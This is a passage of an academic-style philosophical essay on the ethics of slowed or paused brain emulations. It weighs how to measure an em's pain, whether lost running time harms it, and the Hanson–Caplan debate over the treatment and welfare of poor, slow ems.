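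His counterexample is a very simple mind that feels a constant pain for exactly one second and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. If the same pain lasted two seconds instead, we could pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind couldn't tell the two moments in any pair apart. Yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one, so two pains can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

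Another argument for treating the Simones alike is that each run carries out the same computation, which, as Seth pointed out, doesn't depend on how long its steps take. Mogensen thinks this only shows that the standard mathematical model of computation leaves something out. Experience takes time, so a model without time can't fully account for it. The absence of time from the model doesn't show that time is morally irrelevant.

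He presents his paper as a challenge to anyone who thinks that how long a life feels is what matters, not as proof that clock time matters instead. He puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in morally important ways at only 10 to 30 percent. He gives a lower estimate than Schukraft because he doubts that such differences matter, not that they exist.

Lee thinks consciousness consists of a series of short experiences, each presenting a brief stretch of time all at once. On this view, only these short experiences feel like anything, so a long pain has no felt length of its own. Two people whose brains run at different speeds could then be in equal pain for five minutes without any intrinsic difference between their pains, even if one of them thinks it lasted longer. More troublingly, the same reasoning implies that one person's five minutes of pain do not differ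 intrinsically in feel from her fifteen minutes. Lee accepts this and says we may have to rethink how we measure pain. If he is right, we have no more reason to measure it by the wall clock than by Joan's.

### Two identical brains

One reply to Mogensen uses a thought experiment about biological brains rather than computers. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one goes through them twice as fast. Each firing of a neuron in the slow brain has a counterpart in the fast one. The slow brain takes twice as long to produce the same pain, but it's hard to see why it would produce twice as much.

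This reply also explains what is wrong with pairing one second of pain with two. A brain that hurts for two seconds fires roughly twice as many times as the same brain hurting for one, so we can pair up how the moments feel but not the events that produce them, whereas with the fast and slow brains we can pair up both. The amount of brain activity that the computing steps represent has to match, not the number of steps, because a programmer could halve the length of each step and double their number without making anyone suffer more.

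Mogensen can object again that a list of events in order is incomplete without their times. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether the missing times affect how bad a pain is. That may depend on what sort of quantity pain is. A gland that takes an hour to release the hormone it usually releases in a minute still releases the same amount. If pain is like this, slowing Joan spreads the same amount of pain over more time. But a room that stays at 40 °C for two hours is hot for twice as long as one that stays there for an hour, however slowly the air in it moves. If pain is like temperature, slowing Joan gives her more of it.

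Some defenders of subjective time think Mogensen dismisses the speed of thought too quickly. If our perception sped up, the world would seem slow, but we tend to imagine faster thinking as a mind racing through its worries, which doesn't seem to add to a pain. On this view, we should ask how much of the sufferer's life passes during a pain, and more of it passes if the mind is sped up. One could object that we are at least as much our feelings as our thoughts, and that the speed of our thoughts doesn't determine how much we feel.

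The same defenders reject frame rate as an independent measure. Suppose someone's frame rate doubled while the rest of her brain ran at its usual speed, and her experience sped up with the frame rate. She would either seem to hear the end of a conversation before it took place or have experiences unconnected with what her brain was doing. More frames without faster thinking would presumably give her a more detailed view of the same conversation.

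For Joan, we don't have to decide whether she is her thoughts or her feelings, because the operator slows both by the same amount. Mogensen's first argument also has limited bearing on her case for this reason. He asks whether faster thoughts make a pain worse when the pain stays the same, but in an em the processes that produce the pain change speed too. Subjective time in her case means how much of her mental life has taken place, whether or not it feels long. One can accept everything he says about felt duration and still think 42 days at 1/1000 speed contain one hour's worth of headache.

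### Pain during a pause

Pauses raise a harder problem for the wall-clock measure. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Derek Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a computation for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. Would the experience stretch over the whole millennium, or would the subject feel nothing during the pause?

Most people would probably say that a paused em feels nothing. A computer can slow Joan down by pausing her often. A processor might spend a tenth of a millisecond on her next step, then 99.9 milliseconds on other customers' work, so that she is paused 99.9 percent of the time and runs at 1/1000 speed by the wall clock. If she feels nothing while paused, her 42-day headache contains only an hour of pain, even by the wall clock.

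Someone who favours the wall clock could answer that pain lasts until the next update, as a picture stays on a screen between refreshes. Mogensen mentions this possibility for ordinary consciousness. But anyone who takes this view must also say whether the pain would last through a pause of an hour, or of a thousand years. If it would, storing an em that was in pain when its money ran out could be one of the cruellest things anyone could do to it. Otherwise, the pain must stop at some point during a long enough pause, although Joan could never notice when.

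Outside time could also matter if timing were part of the computation itself. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a proposal to treat correct timing as part of some computing tasks, such as applying a car's brakes in time. This would change functionalism without abandoning it. It would probably matter for an em with a robot body, but in a slowed kitchen, all the timing that Joan's brain depends on is intact.

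These arguments make subjective time the better measure for an evenly slowed emulation. They don't refute the other view, because someone could hold that pain lasts between updates and accept what that implies about storage.

### Acting under uncertainty

Averaging the two views, weighted by how likely each is to be right, would let a small doubt about subjective time make slow headaches about a hundred times more urgent than ordinary ones. Suppose you give subjective time a 90 percent chance of being right and wall-clock time 10 percent. If an hour at full speed counts as one unit on both views, Joan's slow hour has an expected badness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9.

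But we could equally let Joan's slow hour count as one unit of badness on both views. The full-speed hour then has an expected badness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001, so the slow hour is only about 1.1 times as bad. The two calculations use the same probabilities but give different answers because the views have no common unit, and neither view gives us a reason to choose one headache over the other as the unit.

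An operator can often avoid the problem by running Joan at full speed for one hour and pausing her for the rest of the 42 days, which takes about as much computation as running her slowly. Her headache is then no worse measured by subjective time, and a thousand times better measured by wall-clock time, provided that she feels nothing while paused.

If a technician is due in ten days, the operator should pause Joan until then, which would spare her even the 14 minutes. The choice is harder if she wants to stay in touch with people outside, because a long pause would cut her off completely. She might accept some pain so that she can answer when her sister calls.

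### Speed and moral status

One might think a slow em matters less than a fast one. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways a being could have unusually strong moral claims. A "super-beneficiary" gets more well-being than a human from the same resources. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger than ours. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom they discuss, thinks moral status comes in degrees and depends on a being's psychological capacities. Others think humans have full moral status and that nothing could have more.

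At 1/1000 speed, Joan has the same memories, character and ability to reason as her full-speed twin, and she can be hurt just as badly, so on Kagan's view she should have the same moral status. But she experiences fewer hours in a calendar year, so less can go well or badly for her in that time. If relief is measured by subjective time, she is owed less of it per calendar year but the same amount per hour she experiences.

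Lowering her status as well would count her slowness twice. In the ten days before the technician comes, she suffers 0.24 hours of headache and her twin suffers 240, so she already has only a thousandth of her twin's claim to relief. If we multiplied by another thousandth because she is slow, her claim would shrink to a millionth, as if she had been in pain for less than a second. Raising an em's status because it is fast would be just as serious a mistake. An em at a thousand times human speed lives a thousand days in one of ours, and giving it a thousand times our status too would make that one day count for a million of ours.

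Slowing an em down should not lower her moral status, even under theories that base moral status on belonging to a community. At 1/1000 speed, Joan can't join in a dinner conversation, and she may miss an election while she makes a cup of tea. But she still has the abilities that such a conversation needs, and would use them as soon as someone paid to speed her up. A sailor who could send only one letter home a year did not have a lower moral status than his neighbours. If Joan's status fell with her income, an employer could weaken her claim to better treatment by cutting her pay.

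Some moral claims don't depend on how much a person experiences in a year. If it is wrong to read Joan's memories without her permission, it is wrong at any clock speed, even while she is unconscious. Likewise, someone who has promised to resume her on 1 March breaks that promise by leaving her in storage until June, even though she experiences none of the delay.

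## Whether losing running time is a harm

An em that notices nothing when it slows down may still have a much shorter life. A fire, a war or the collapse of a storage company could destroy its data before it has experienced many hours. The em would never feel this loss, so whether the loss is a harm depends on whether something can be bad for a person who never feels it.

### When slowing costs life

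Suppose that each year of outside time brings the same small chance, h, of a disaster that destroys an em and all its archives. On average, the disaster comes after 1/h years. At clock speed s, the em lives through s years for every outside year, so

expected lived time = s/h

| Yearly chance of disaster | Full speed | 1/20 speed | 1/1000 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6 months | 4 days |
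| 1% | 100 years | 5 years | 37 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50 years | 1 year |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 5,000 years | 100 years |

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Joan has a 99 percent chance of getting through her next lived year if she runs at full speed. At 1/1000 speed, that year takes 1,000 calendar years, and her chance falls to about one in 23,000.

Hanson guesses that the era of ems will last only a year or two of outside time. A retiree who slowed to 1/1000 of human speed on the era's first day would experience about 9 to 18 hours before it ended, while an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience one or two thousand years. The retiree might survive into whatever came next, but only if its storage and investments survived too.

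Slowing takes no lived time away from an em that is certain to get all its time eventually. If a perfectly safe fund guaranteed Joan another 50 lived years, they would take 50,000 outside years at 1/1000 speed, but she would still live all 50. No real fund could guarantee this, but a short slowdown comes close to that certainty, because a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster is only about a 1 in 1,200 risk over a month.

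Slowing can even give an emulation more experienced time if its savings earn interest. A retired emulation might be able to afford either one year at full speed or, by living on 5 percent interest, 1/20 speed indefinitely. If the risk of its life ending is 1 percent a year, the slower option gives it an expected five years of experience, but if the risk is 10 percent, it gives only six months. Living on the interest gives more expected experience only when the interest rate is higher than the yearly risk.

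Expected time isn't all that matters, though. If the same em stayed paused for 50 years while its savings grew, and then ran at full speed, it could expect more than six lived years at the 1 percent risk, but it would also have about a 40 percent chance of never waking up.

### Losses that nobody feels

In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus gives two reasons for thinking that death is nothing to us. Good and evil require awareness, which death ends. Also, death hasn't come while we exist, and once it has come we no longer exist. He adds that just as people don't simply choose the largest portion of food, the wise seek the most pleasant time, not merely the longest. An Epicurean em with one enjoyable afternoon left would therefore have no reason to envy an em with a century left.

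The usual reply is the deprivation account, on which death is bad because it takes away good life. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, agrees with Epicurus that being dead has no unpleasant features. Nobody thinks Shakespeare has suffered more than Proust by being dead for longer. But life is good, and Bach had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer.

Nagel answers the point about awareness with cases in which someone is unfortunate without minding. A man's friends may betray and ridicule him without his ever finding out. An intelligent man may suffer a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian may satisfy all his remaining desires. Most people would still call the injury a terrible misfortune for him. Nagel says that to see why, we have to consider the person he was and could have been, as well as how he feels now.

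Epicureans can insist that the betrayed man suffers no harm unless he finds out. Nagel suggests that their view leaves it puzzling why finding out hurts, while his own explains that it hurts because the man learns that something bad has already happened to him. Joan keeps her whole mind when she slows down, so she is less like the injured man than like Schubert, who died with his abilities intact but had fewer years to use them.

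### Why slowing differs from death

Epicurus's second reason does not apply to slowing, because Joan still exists at 1/1000 speed. As long as the disaster has not struck, she is missing hours she could have lived. *Death does not harm the one who dies* argues that the deprivation account fails because it applies a principle about harm to people who have died. Even if that is right about death, it gives us no reason to ignore what a living em loses.

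That leaves the claim that good and evil require awareness, which has a strict and a looser version. In the strict version, something is bad for you only if you experience it as bad, so a slowdown that Joan can't notice does her no harm. In the looser version, it only has to change what you experience, and the slowdown does that by giving Joan 37 days of experience instead of a century, even if she never notices the difference. Someone who measured life by the wall clock would still say that a happy slow em loses nothing.

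It is also easier to say at what times slowing is bad for someone than at what times death is. Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, holds that death is bad for someone at all the later times when she would otherwise have been living well. In a review of the book, *Well-being and Death*, Luper (2009) objects that this treats the dead as having a well-being level of zero, when they have no level. Similarly, the number 5 has no temperature, rather than a temperature of zero. A slowed em does have a level of well-being, so we can compare it with the level she would have had at the same time if she had not been slowed.

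If we compare by outside time, slowing Joan is bad for her at some times and good for her at others. Suppose she is guaranteed 50 lived years. Slowing is bad for her during the first 50 outside years, when she lives only 18 days. It is good for her during the next 49,950 years, because at full speed she would already have used up her time. Over her whole life the gains and losses cancel out.

### What would otherwise have happened

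The deprivation account applies a more general idea, the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it, an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off in the closest possible world without it. The closest world is the one that differs from ours as little as possible apart from the event. In Bradley's version, we add up everything good and bad for her in each world and subtract:

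harm = value of her life without the event − value of her life with it

Suppose Joan runs out of money and the operator permanently slows her to 1/1000 speed. The yearly risk of disaster is 1 percent, and her life is worth living. How much the operator harms her depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| Without the slowdown | Expected lived time | Effect of slowing her |
|---|---|---|
| A charity pays for full speed | 100 years | Loses nearly 100 years |
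| A ten-year pause, then full speed | 90 years | Loses nearly 90 years |
| Erasure | None | Gains 37 days |

Joan has the same experiences at 1/1000 speed in all three cases, yet a charity's plans can turn a benefit into a harm. We judge medical treatment in the same way. Amputating a patient's leg benefits her if she would otherwise have died, but harms her terribly if antibiotics would have cured her.

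An employer could abuse this comparison by announcing that he erases every em that can't pay, then slowing them down instead and asking for their thanks. If he really would have erased them, the account implies that slowing them benefited them. To explain what he did wrong, we have to assess his decision to adopt the erasure policy rather than the slowing itself.

The account also has trouble with pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not. Suppose Joan's hosting company slows her on Monday, but her bank would otherwise have slowed her on Tuesday. The company has deprived her of only one day at full speed and the bank has done nothing, yet she has lost nearly a century. If every company slowed customers who could not pay, each could truthfully say that its own decision had made almost no difference.

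We could instead compare Joan with her own past. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account with this kind of historical baseline. On this account, the company harms her whatever the bank would have done, because she used to run at full speed. But an operator who slows her to save her from erasure also harms her, unless we count the erasure he prevented.

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) tries to defend the account against five objections. Bradley concluded the same year, according to his abstract on PhilArchive, that every existing account of harm fails and that moral philosophers should do without the concept. We can take his advice and still describe what happened to Joan. Her life will probably be almost a century shorter than it could have been, and we can ask who could have prevented that, and at what cost, without first settling who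 harmed her.

### Ems that have always been slow

An em that has run at 1/1000 speed since it was made has never run faster. If its maker would otherwise have made nobody, its only alternative was not to exist. Nagel says that Beethoven's childlessness can't be called a misfortune for the children he never had, because they never existed. By the same reasoning, making the slow em does not leave it worse off than if it had not been made.

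Lacking something good is not always a misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* gives the example that lacking Superman's powers harms none of us. Nagel says blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if all humans were naturally blind. But a mole is blind because of the kind of animal it is, whereas an operator could load a slow em's data onto faster hardware. Creating the em may not have harmed it, but someone who could cheaply speed it up and refuses leaves it with far less life than it could have had.

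Some philosophers define harm without comparing how a person fares with how she would otherwise have fared. They are partly responding to the non-identity problem, which arises when an act determines who will exist. Such an act can't make the resulting person worse off, even if her life is full of pain, because she wouldn't otherwise have existed. Elizabeth Harman argues that we harm people when we cause them to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disability or early death.

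Seana Shiffrin connects harm with a serious conflict between what people want and what they have to undergo. She imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island, breaking an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is better off overall, but the rich man has still harmed him. She also argues that preventing harm usually matters more than providing a benefit of the same size, which is hard to explain on comparative accounts of harm.

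A slow em feels no pain from its slowness and thinks as clearly as ever, so it is hard to see how its condition resembles the broken arm. Ems have no natural speed against which Harman's account could call its speed abnormally low. If normal instead meant typical, and Hanson is right that a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, then an em at ordinary human speed would also be in a bad state.

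A life of 37 days is easier to call bad if we judge early death by how much time the em has experienced. In that case, anyone who makes a slow em and stores it on unsafe hardware exposes it to a harm, even if it would otherwise never have existed. On Shiffrin's account, much depends on what the em wants. Slowing might ruin the life of a composer who hoped to finish an opera for a particular singer, but a retiree who asked to live slowly would have no such complaint.

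Non-comparative accounts do worse when someone loses a great deal but is still well off. Suppose an operator slows an em from a thousand times human speed to human speed. If the em has a 1 percent risk of ending each calendar year, it can now expect 100 lived years instead of 100,000. A healthy century is not a bad state, and the em may have made no plans that needed longer, yet it has lost 99.9 percent of its expected life. Gardner (2014) thinks the non-comparative account is inadequate, but that another account based on harm might still solve the non-identity problem. Since slowing changes how much life an em gets, we can hardly judge it without comparing amounts.

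### Pauses, sleep and death

Nagel says most people would not regard a temporary suspension of life as a misfortune in itself. If we could freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, he argues, it would be inappropriate to pity them while they were frozen. He also thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now that ends in death 20 years later. In a similar example from Bradley, an anvil either kills a man called Kris at once or leaves him in a coma for the last ten years of his life.

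A paused em is therefore like a dreamless sleeper if someone later resumes it. If someone deletes its data instead, its life in effect ended when the pause began, even if that was decades earlier. The data may be identical in both cases, so how bad the pause is for the em depends on what other people do afterwards.

Whether a pause harms an em also depends on whether the em survives it. If the risk of destruction is 1 percent a year, an em has about a 10 percent chance of being destroyed during a ten-year pause and a 63 percent chance during a hundred-year pause. An em with 40 lived years ahead of it would lose 25 of them on average to the hundred-year pause, even if it faced no risk after waking.

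Luper points out that sleepers and people in reversible comas still have the capacity for good and bad experiences, while corpses don't. A paused em is harder to classify. Unlike a sleeper, who can be woken by a loud noise, it does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer, but a frozen person would also need someone to thaw her. If being able to run on existing hardware counts as having the capacity for experience, the em keeps that capacity for as long as its data remain readable. On the deprivation account, deleting those data would then be as bad for the em as a painless killing is for a sleeping person with as much life ahead of her, assuming no copy survives.

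A harmless pause can still be wrong. A doctor who anaesthetised a healthy woman for a week without her permission would wrong her even if she woke up well and had missed nothing important. An operator should likewise get an em's permission before pausing it, except perhaps when the only alternative is erasure and there is no time to ask.

An operator who pauses an em takes on something like an anaesthetist's responsibilities. The em can't ask to resume, move its data somewhere safer, or object if the storage company changes its terms, so someone other than the company should have the authority to restart it. Because storing an em costs so little compared with running it, the operator would also need a very good reason to delete its data.

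### Dying young when one could live long

A farm labourer who starves to death at 30 may lose 40 years, while an em that slows to 1/1000 speed may lose more than 80 without ever feeling hungry. Shulman and Bostrom describe psychologically mature digital minds that could live for a very long time but can expect to die soon without a subsidy. If dying early is a large deprivation for a mind that could live long, or is very unfair when others live long lives, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources.

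Shulman and Bostrom discuss minds that their owners quickly erase and replace, but the argument also applies to slow ems. They add that death may be bad in itself, beyond the loss of future life. If so, we should also count deaths per year lived. If each em had a 1 percent risk of death per calendar year, a population running at full speed would have one death per hundred lived years, while one running at 1/1000 speed would have ten deaths per lived year.

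Bradley holds that death is usually worse the earlier it comes, and so worst for infants. Jeff McMahan thinks it is worst in early adulthood, because an infant has only weak psychological ties to the adult it would have become. Joan is an adult with strong ties to her next few decades, so losing them would be very bad for her on both views. On McMahan's view, losing centuries so distant that she would be a very different person by then would matter less.

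On the deprivation account, an em that dies after an hour may lose a century of life, but the size of that loss is not by itself a reason against making the em. *Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013) explains McMahan's objection that the account would make it profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die immediately. Bradley replies that preventing a great harm is not always important. If a company cancels its plan for such an em, it prevents the loss only by ensuring that the em never exists, which does the em no good. If the em does come to exist, the size of its loss is a reason to give it more time.

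### When fewer hours are better

All this assumes that the em's life is worth living. McClure, in *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, argues that death is bad for someone when it deprives her of well-being she would otherwise have had, and that it is therefore not always bad. If v is the average value of a lived year to an em, the expected value of the rest of its life is

v × s/h

When v is negative, lowering s makes the total less bad. If an em is in constant, incurable pain and faces a 1 percent risk of disaster each year, it would expect a century of pain at full speed, 37 days of pain at 1/1000 speed, and none while paused.

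It would be dangerous to let whoever pays for the hardware judge whether an em's life is worth living. An operator who says it isn't may simply want a smaller bill, so the em's own opinion should count for much more. If an employer has made his ems miserable by overworking them, slowing them down may well be better for them than continuing, but letting them rest would be better still.

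## What poor and slow emulations might still suffer from

An em with a mind like ours could worry about its rent, hate its job or miss its friends even if it received no hunger signals. It might also be ashamed that people it used to work with now think a thousand times faster than it does.

Hanson expects such troubles to be mild. In his account, poor ems would be free of hunger, exhaustion, pain and sickness, and most would have fairly challenging work, excellent entertainment, and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. He also thinks they would feel less shame about poverty than poor people in rich countries do, because most other ems would be poor too.

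### Whether employers would hurt ems

In his list of objections to the book, Caplan asks why the people who create ems wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death to make them work harder. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced economies hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate people well. Caplan thinks they avoid it because their workers would quit, which an enslaved em could not do.

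Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He expects ems to resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would make such people more productive. Caplan answers that the research on motivation is about people who are free to leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed, and they built a bomb quickly. But this is only one case, and it doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the scientists also had stolen American designs.

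Caplan (2016) has a stronger argument about information. An owner who kills every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of them, including many who were doing their best. Owners who can't tell laziness from lack of ability therefore have a reason to offer rewards as well. Caplan suggests that an owner of ems could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they produced, and hold every other copy to that standard. Peter McCluskey objects in a comment that this works only if the job stays much the same. If a human owner checked on a fast workforce once a day, the ems would go three or four years of their own time between inspections. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, but McCluskey expects em managers to sympathise with their workers as human managers do.

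Hanson also doubts that slavery would pay. A slave owner profits from the gap between what a worker produces and what it costs to keep him, and Hanson told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. This is a good reason to think that owning ems would not make anyone rich, but a weaker reason to think that owners wouldn't hurt them. If pain raised output by even a tenth, a firm with thin margins might be tempted to use it. Hanson also points out that most people in history were not slaves, though Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some statements in Hanson's summary of the slavery literature simply wrong.

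Caplan's other main objection is that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain. Caplan (2016) explains that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on torturing and frightening them. But the better employers were at finding docile people, the less reason they would have to hurt the copies, so Caplan's most frightening prediction would apply mainly to less docile ems.

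Hanson doubts that selection would go so far. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still see them as people like ourselves. He thinks ems could be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are and still be much like us. If so, they could still be bored, lonely and afraid.

Caplan claimed that if ems were robot-like slaves, at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Using the specifics Caplan gave, Hanson counted only 63 percent wrong, and half of those errors came from assuming that ems would be like robots.

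Caplan doesn't find his forecast terrible, because he thinks ems would not be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He expects people to treat them rather like characters in a video game. If ems could be conscious, this makes the forecast worse, since an owner who is sure they feel nothing has little reason to stop mistreating them. Hanson answers that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned will either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That gives volunteers some bargaining power before the scan, but afterwards their copies would depend on somebody enforcing any agreement they had made.

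The two also disagree about whether history is reassuring. Hanson writes that it is worth remembering that nearly all humans lived on wages near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better if told their child would be as poor as most of our ancestors. Hanson says he was not telling anyone to stop worrying.

### Why wanting to live is weak evidence

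The mathematician Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson's forecast on different grounds. Hanson had told him that any competitive future contains a lot of "death" if we use the word broadly enough, but that this didn't mean individuals would often be terrified of dying. Hanson thought their terror depended far more on their psychology and on how they framed what happened to them. Armstrong replied that he wanted future lives to be better rather than more numerous. He was willing to accept a future without mathematicians, academics or any copy of himself to avoid a world full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain.

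Hanson may be right about the terror, but Armstrong's complaint went beyond how death feels. Someone can think it bad for a firm to make a thousand people each morning and delete them each night, even if all of them are cheerful about it.

Hanson also expects ems to consider their lives worth living. But miserable people often want to go on living, and selective copying would make this wish even less informative. Suppose that 99 percent of people with good lives want to continue, and so do 66 percent of people with bad lives. Learning that someone wants to live then multiplies the odds that her life is good by 99/66, or 1.5. Now suppose that for many generations employers have copied only people who want to continue whatever happens, so that the figures become 99.9 and 99 percent. Learning of the same wish now multiplies the odds by about 1.01, so it provides almost no evidence that her life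 is good.

How ems spend spare money would be more informative. An em has a reason to pay for more speed if it enjoys its life, and to slow down if it hates it. Selection could distort these choices too, if ems that always bought more running time did more work and left more copies. But ems might also be able to change themselves to enjoy life more, and employers would have no reason to prevent this unless happiness made ems less productive.

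In Egan's *Permutation City*, a Copy called Peer takes self-alteration to an extreme by letting his software give him one consuming passion after another. At one point he has carved more than a hundred thousand table legs in perfect contentment. He is not suffering and does not want to stop. Many readers will still hesitate to call this a good life because of what he does with his time, rather than how he feels.

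### Fear of erasure

In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes two ways a short-lived copy might think about its last hours. It might think that it is about to die and that this is terrible, or that it just won't remember what it did today. He expects ems to take the calmer view because it helps them get along. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander explains how this could happen without anyone changing their mind. Some people already see deletion as handing over to another version of themselves. They will volunteer for jobs that end in deletion, and everyone else will fall behind economically.

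One could argue that market competition would favor ems that are terrified of deletion, because ruthless employers would want workers who might work to exhaustion to avoid it.

Whether ems work in fear probably depends on the job and on who decides to make the copy. If an em will be deleted after eight hours however well it works, fear gives it no reason to work harder and some reason to cause trouble. Fear could motivate an em that hopes to keep its job for years. But if ems can refuse to be copied, the frightened ones will refuse or ask for more money, and employers will mostly hire calm ones. A frightened workforce is more likely where owners can copy ems without their consent, as in Caplan's forecast.

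Slow retirees would have more to fear from being ended than short-lived workers would. A worker em that splits off at nine in the morning and ends at five in the afternoon loses eight hours that nobody else remembers. Hanson compares this to forgetting a party, but that would be little comfort to a retiree who split from her nearest surviving copy fifty subjective years ago, because she would lose everything since then, perhaps including a marriage or a language she had learned.

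A slow emulation would at least spend less time in dread. If a storage company gives Joan 30 days' notice that it will erase her, she experiences those days as 43 minutes at 1/1000 of human speed. But she also has only those minutes to find the money, and a lender who takes a week to answer uses up ten of them. An em running at a thousand times human speed would have 82 years to worry about the same notice, or to earn enough to pay the bill.

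### Long working hours

Exhausted workers perform worse, so employers would have a business reason to let ems rest. According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. To keep performing well, ems would therefore need breaks for roughly a tenth of the working day.

Copying offers cheaper ways to keep workers fresh. In one of Alexander's examples, an em surgeon sleeps for one night and the hospital saves a copy of her in the morning. When the running copy gets tired, the hospital lets her finish her current operation, deletes her, and starts again from the rested version, so no copy ever becomes very tired.

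In another example, one em spends every day on holiday. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of him, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy starts work with happy memories of constant leisure, but together the ems experience a thousand days of work for each day of holiday. Asking them how much time off they had would give a very misleading picture of their lives.

It is uncertain whether the emulations would enjoy their work. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, lists factors that could matter, including how people feel about work now, whether employers would select for people who like it, and whether happiness makes people work harder. In the discussion below the guide, Hanson says that poor emulations would have surroundings we would consider luxurious. A commenter replies that luxury has only limited benefit, and that emulations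 who cared about it would lose their jobs to others who thought only about work.

Overwork is a danger for poor ems that still run fast enough to hold a job. Very slow ems would mostly escape it, because an em at 1/1000 speed can do so little paid work in a year that it has to live on something else.

### Low speed and low status

Slow ems are more likely to suffer from other people's indifference. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that we often speak of being alive as a matter of degree. Someone with more energy, power or money seems "more alive", and sleep seems like a partial death. Slow retirees would seem less alive by these standards, which is partly why he compares them to ghosts. People could talk to them with some effort, but they would make poor allies and might sometimes do harm, so he thinks ignoring them would usually be wise.

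This describes slow ems, or "ghosts", as busy people see them. An em who slowed down after her investments failed may have wanted to keep taking part in conversations, unlike a retiree who chose a quiet life and may be glad that nobody bothers her. The word "ghost" can also mislead, because the ghosts of folklore avoid company, and a low clock speed would not make an em less sociable.

*Permutation City* shows how speed and poverty could reinforce each other. The richest Copies own their computers and run at 1/17 of human speed, the fastest anyone can manage. The poor live in "slums", meaning their software moves around the world to wherever computing is cheapest. They run more slowly, and when prices rise too far they stop until prices fall again. A Copy too slow to hold a job can't earn the money to speed up. Some of the poor join Solipsist Nation, a movement whose followers stop treating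 the outside world as important.

Research on humans gives some support to Hanson's view that poverty is easier to bear in poor company. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, linked survey responses from about 10,000 Americans to average earnings where they lived. At a given income, people with richer neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in one's own. The effect was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours. The study followed the same people over several years, which helps to rule out some other explanations, but not all of them, because people were not assigned neighbours at random.

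In *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing everyone's pay, and later surveyed more than 6,000 staff. Among employees earning less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had been told about the site were less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Among better-paid employees, those who had been told were no more satisfied than those who hadn't.

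Both findings could also apply to an emulated human, because they seem to depend on what people know and care about. A poor em surrounded by equally poor ems might hardly think about being poor. But an em who had to slow down while other copies of the same person kept their jobs would find the comparison very painful. The copies have the same talents and childhood as she does, so she could not tell herself that they were born cleverer.

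Other effects of low status depend more on the body. In *Inequalities in Death*, Marmot, Shipley and Rose (1984) followed 17,530 male British civil servants for ten years and found that men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Many of these deaths were from heart disease, which an em could not get. But an em could still feel the stress that may have contributed to them, especially if its builders simulated stress hormones.

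### A conversation across a thousandfold gap

Suppose Joan runs at 1/1000 speed and her sister Ruth runs at human speed. Ruth records a ten-second message saying their cousin Tom is getting married in six weeks. The software plays it slowly enough for Joan to understand.

| What happens | Time for Joan | Time for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Joan listens to the message | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
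| She thinks about it | 5 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| She says how pleased she is and asks who the bride is | 15 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Ruth answers after 12 hours | 43 seconds | 12 hours |
| Joan spends two hours writing to Tom | 2 hours | 83 days |

Joan has hardly had to wait for anything. To Joan, Ruth seems to answer within a minute, but Ruth has to wait more than eight hours for a couple of sentences from Joan. By the time Joan finishes her letter of congratulations, Tom has been married for about six weeks.

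The impatience is therefore mostly Ruth's, but Joan is worse off if Ruth stops writing. Even if Ruth never does, Joan's news will always be old, and a sister who was 40 at breakfast will be 41 before supper. A friend who works at a thousand times human speed is a million times faster than Joan, and waits nearly six months for a reply that takes Joan 15 seconds. Grace notes that some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were beginning a single thought.

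Alexander imagines a couple in which one partner takes a job running at 10,000 times human speed, while the nightclub where the other sings will pay for only 100 times. He calls the ending happy because the singer lets her partner run a fast copy of her whenever he is lonely, but the original singer, who still works at the nightclub, has lost him.

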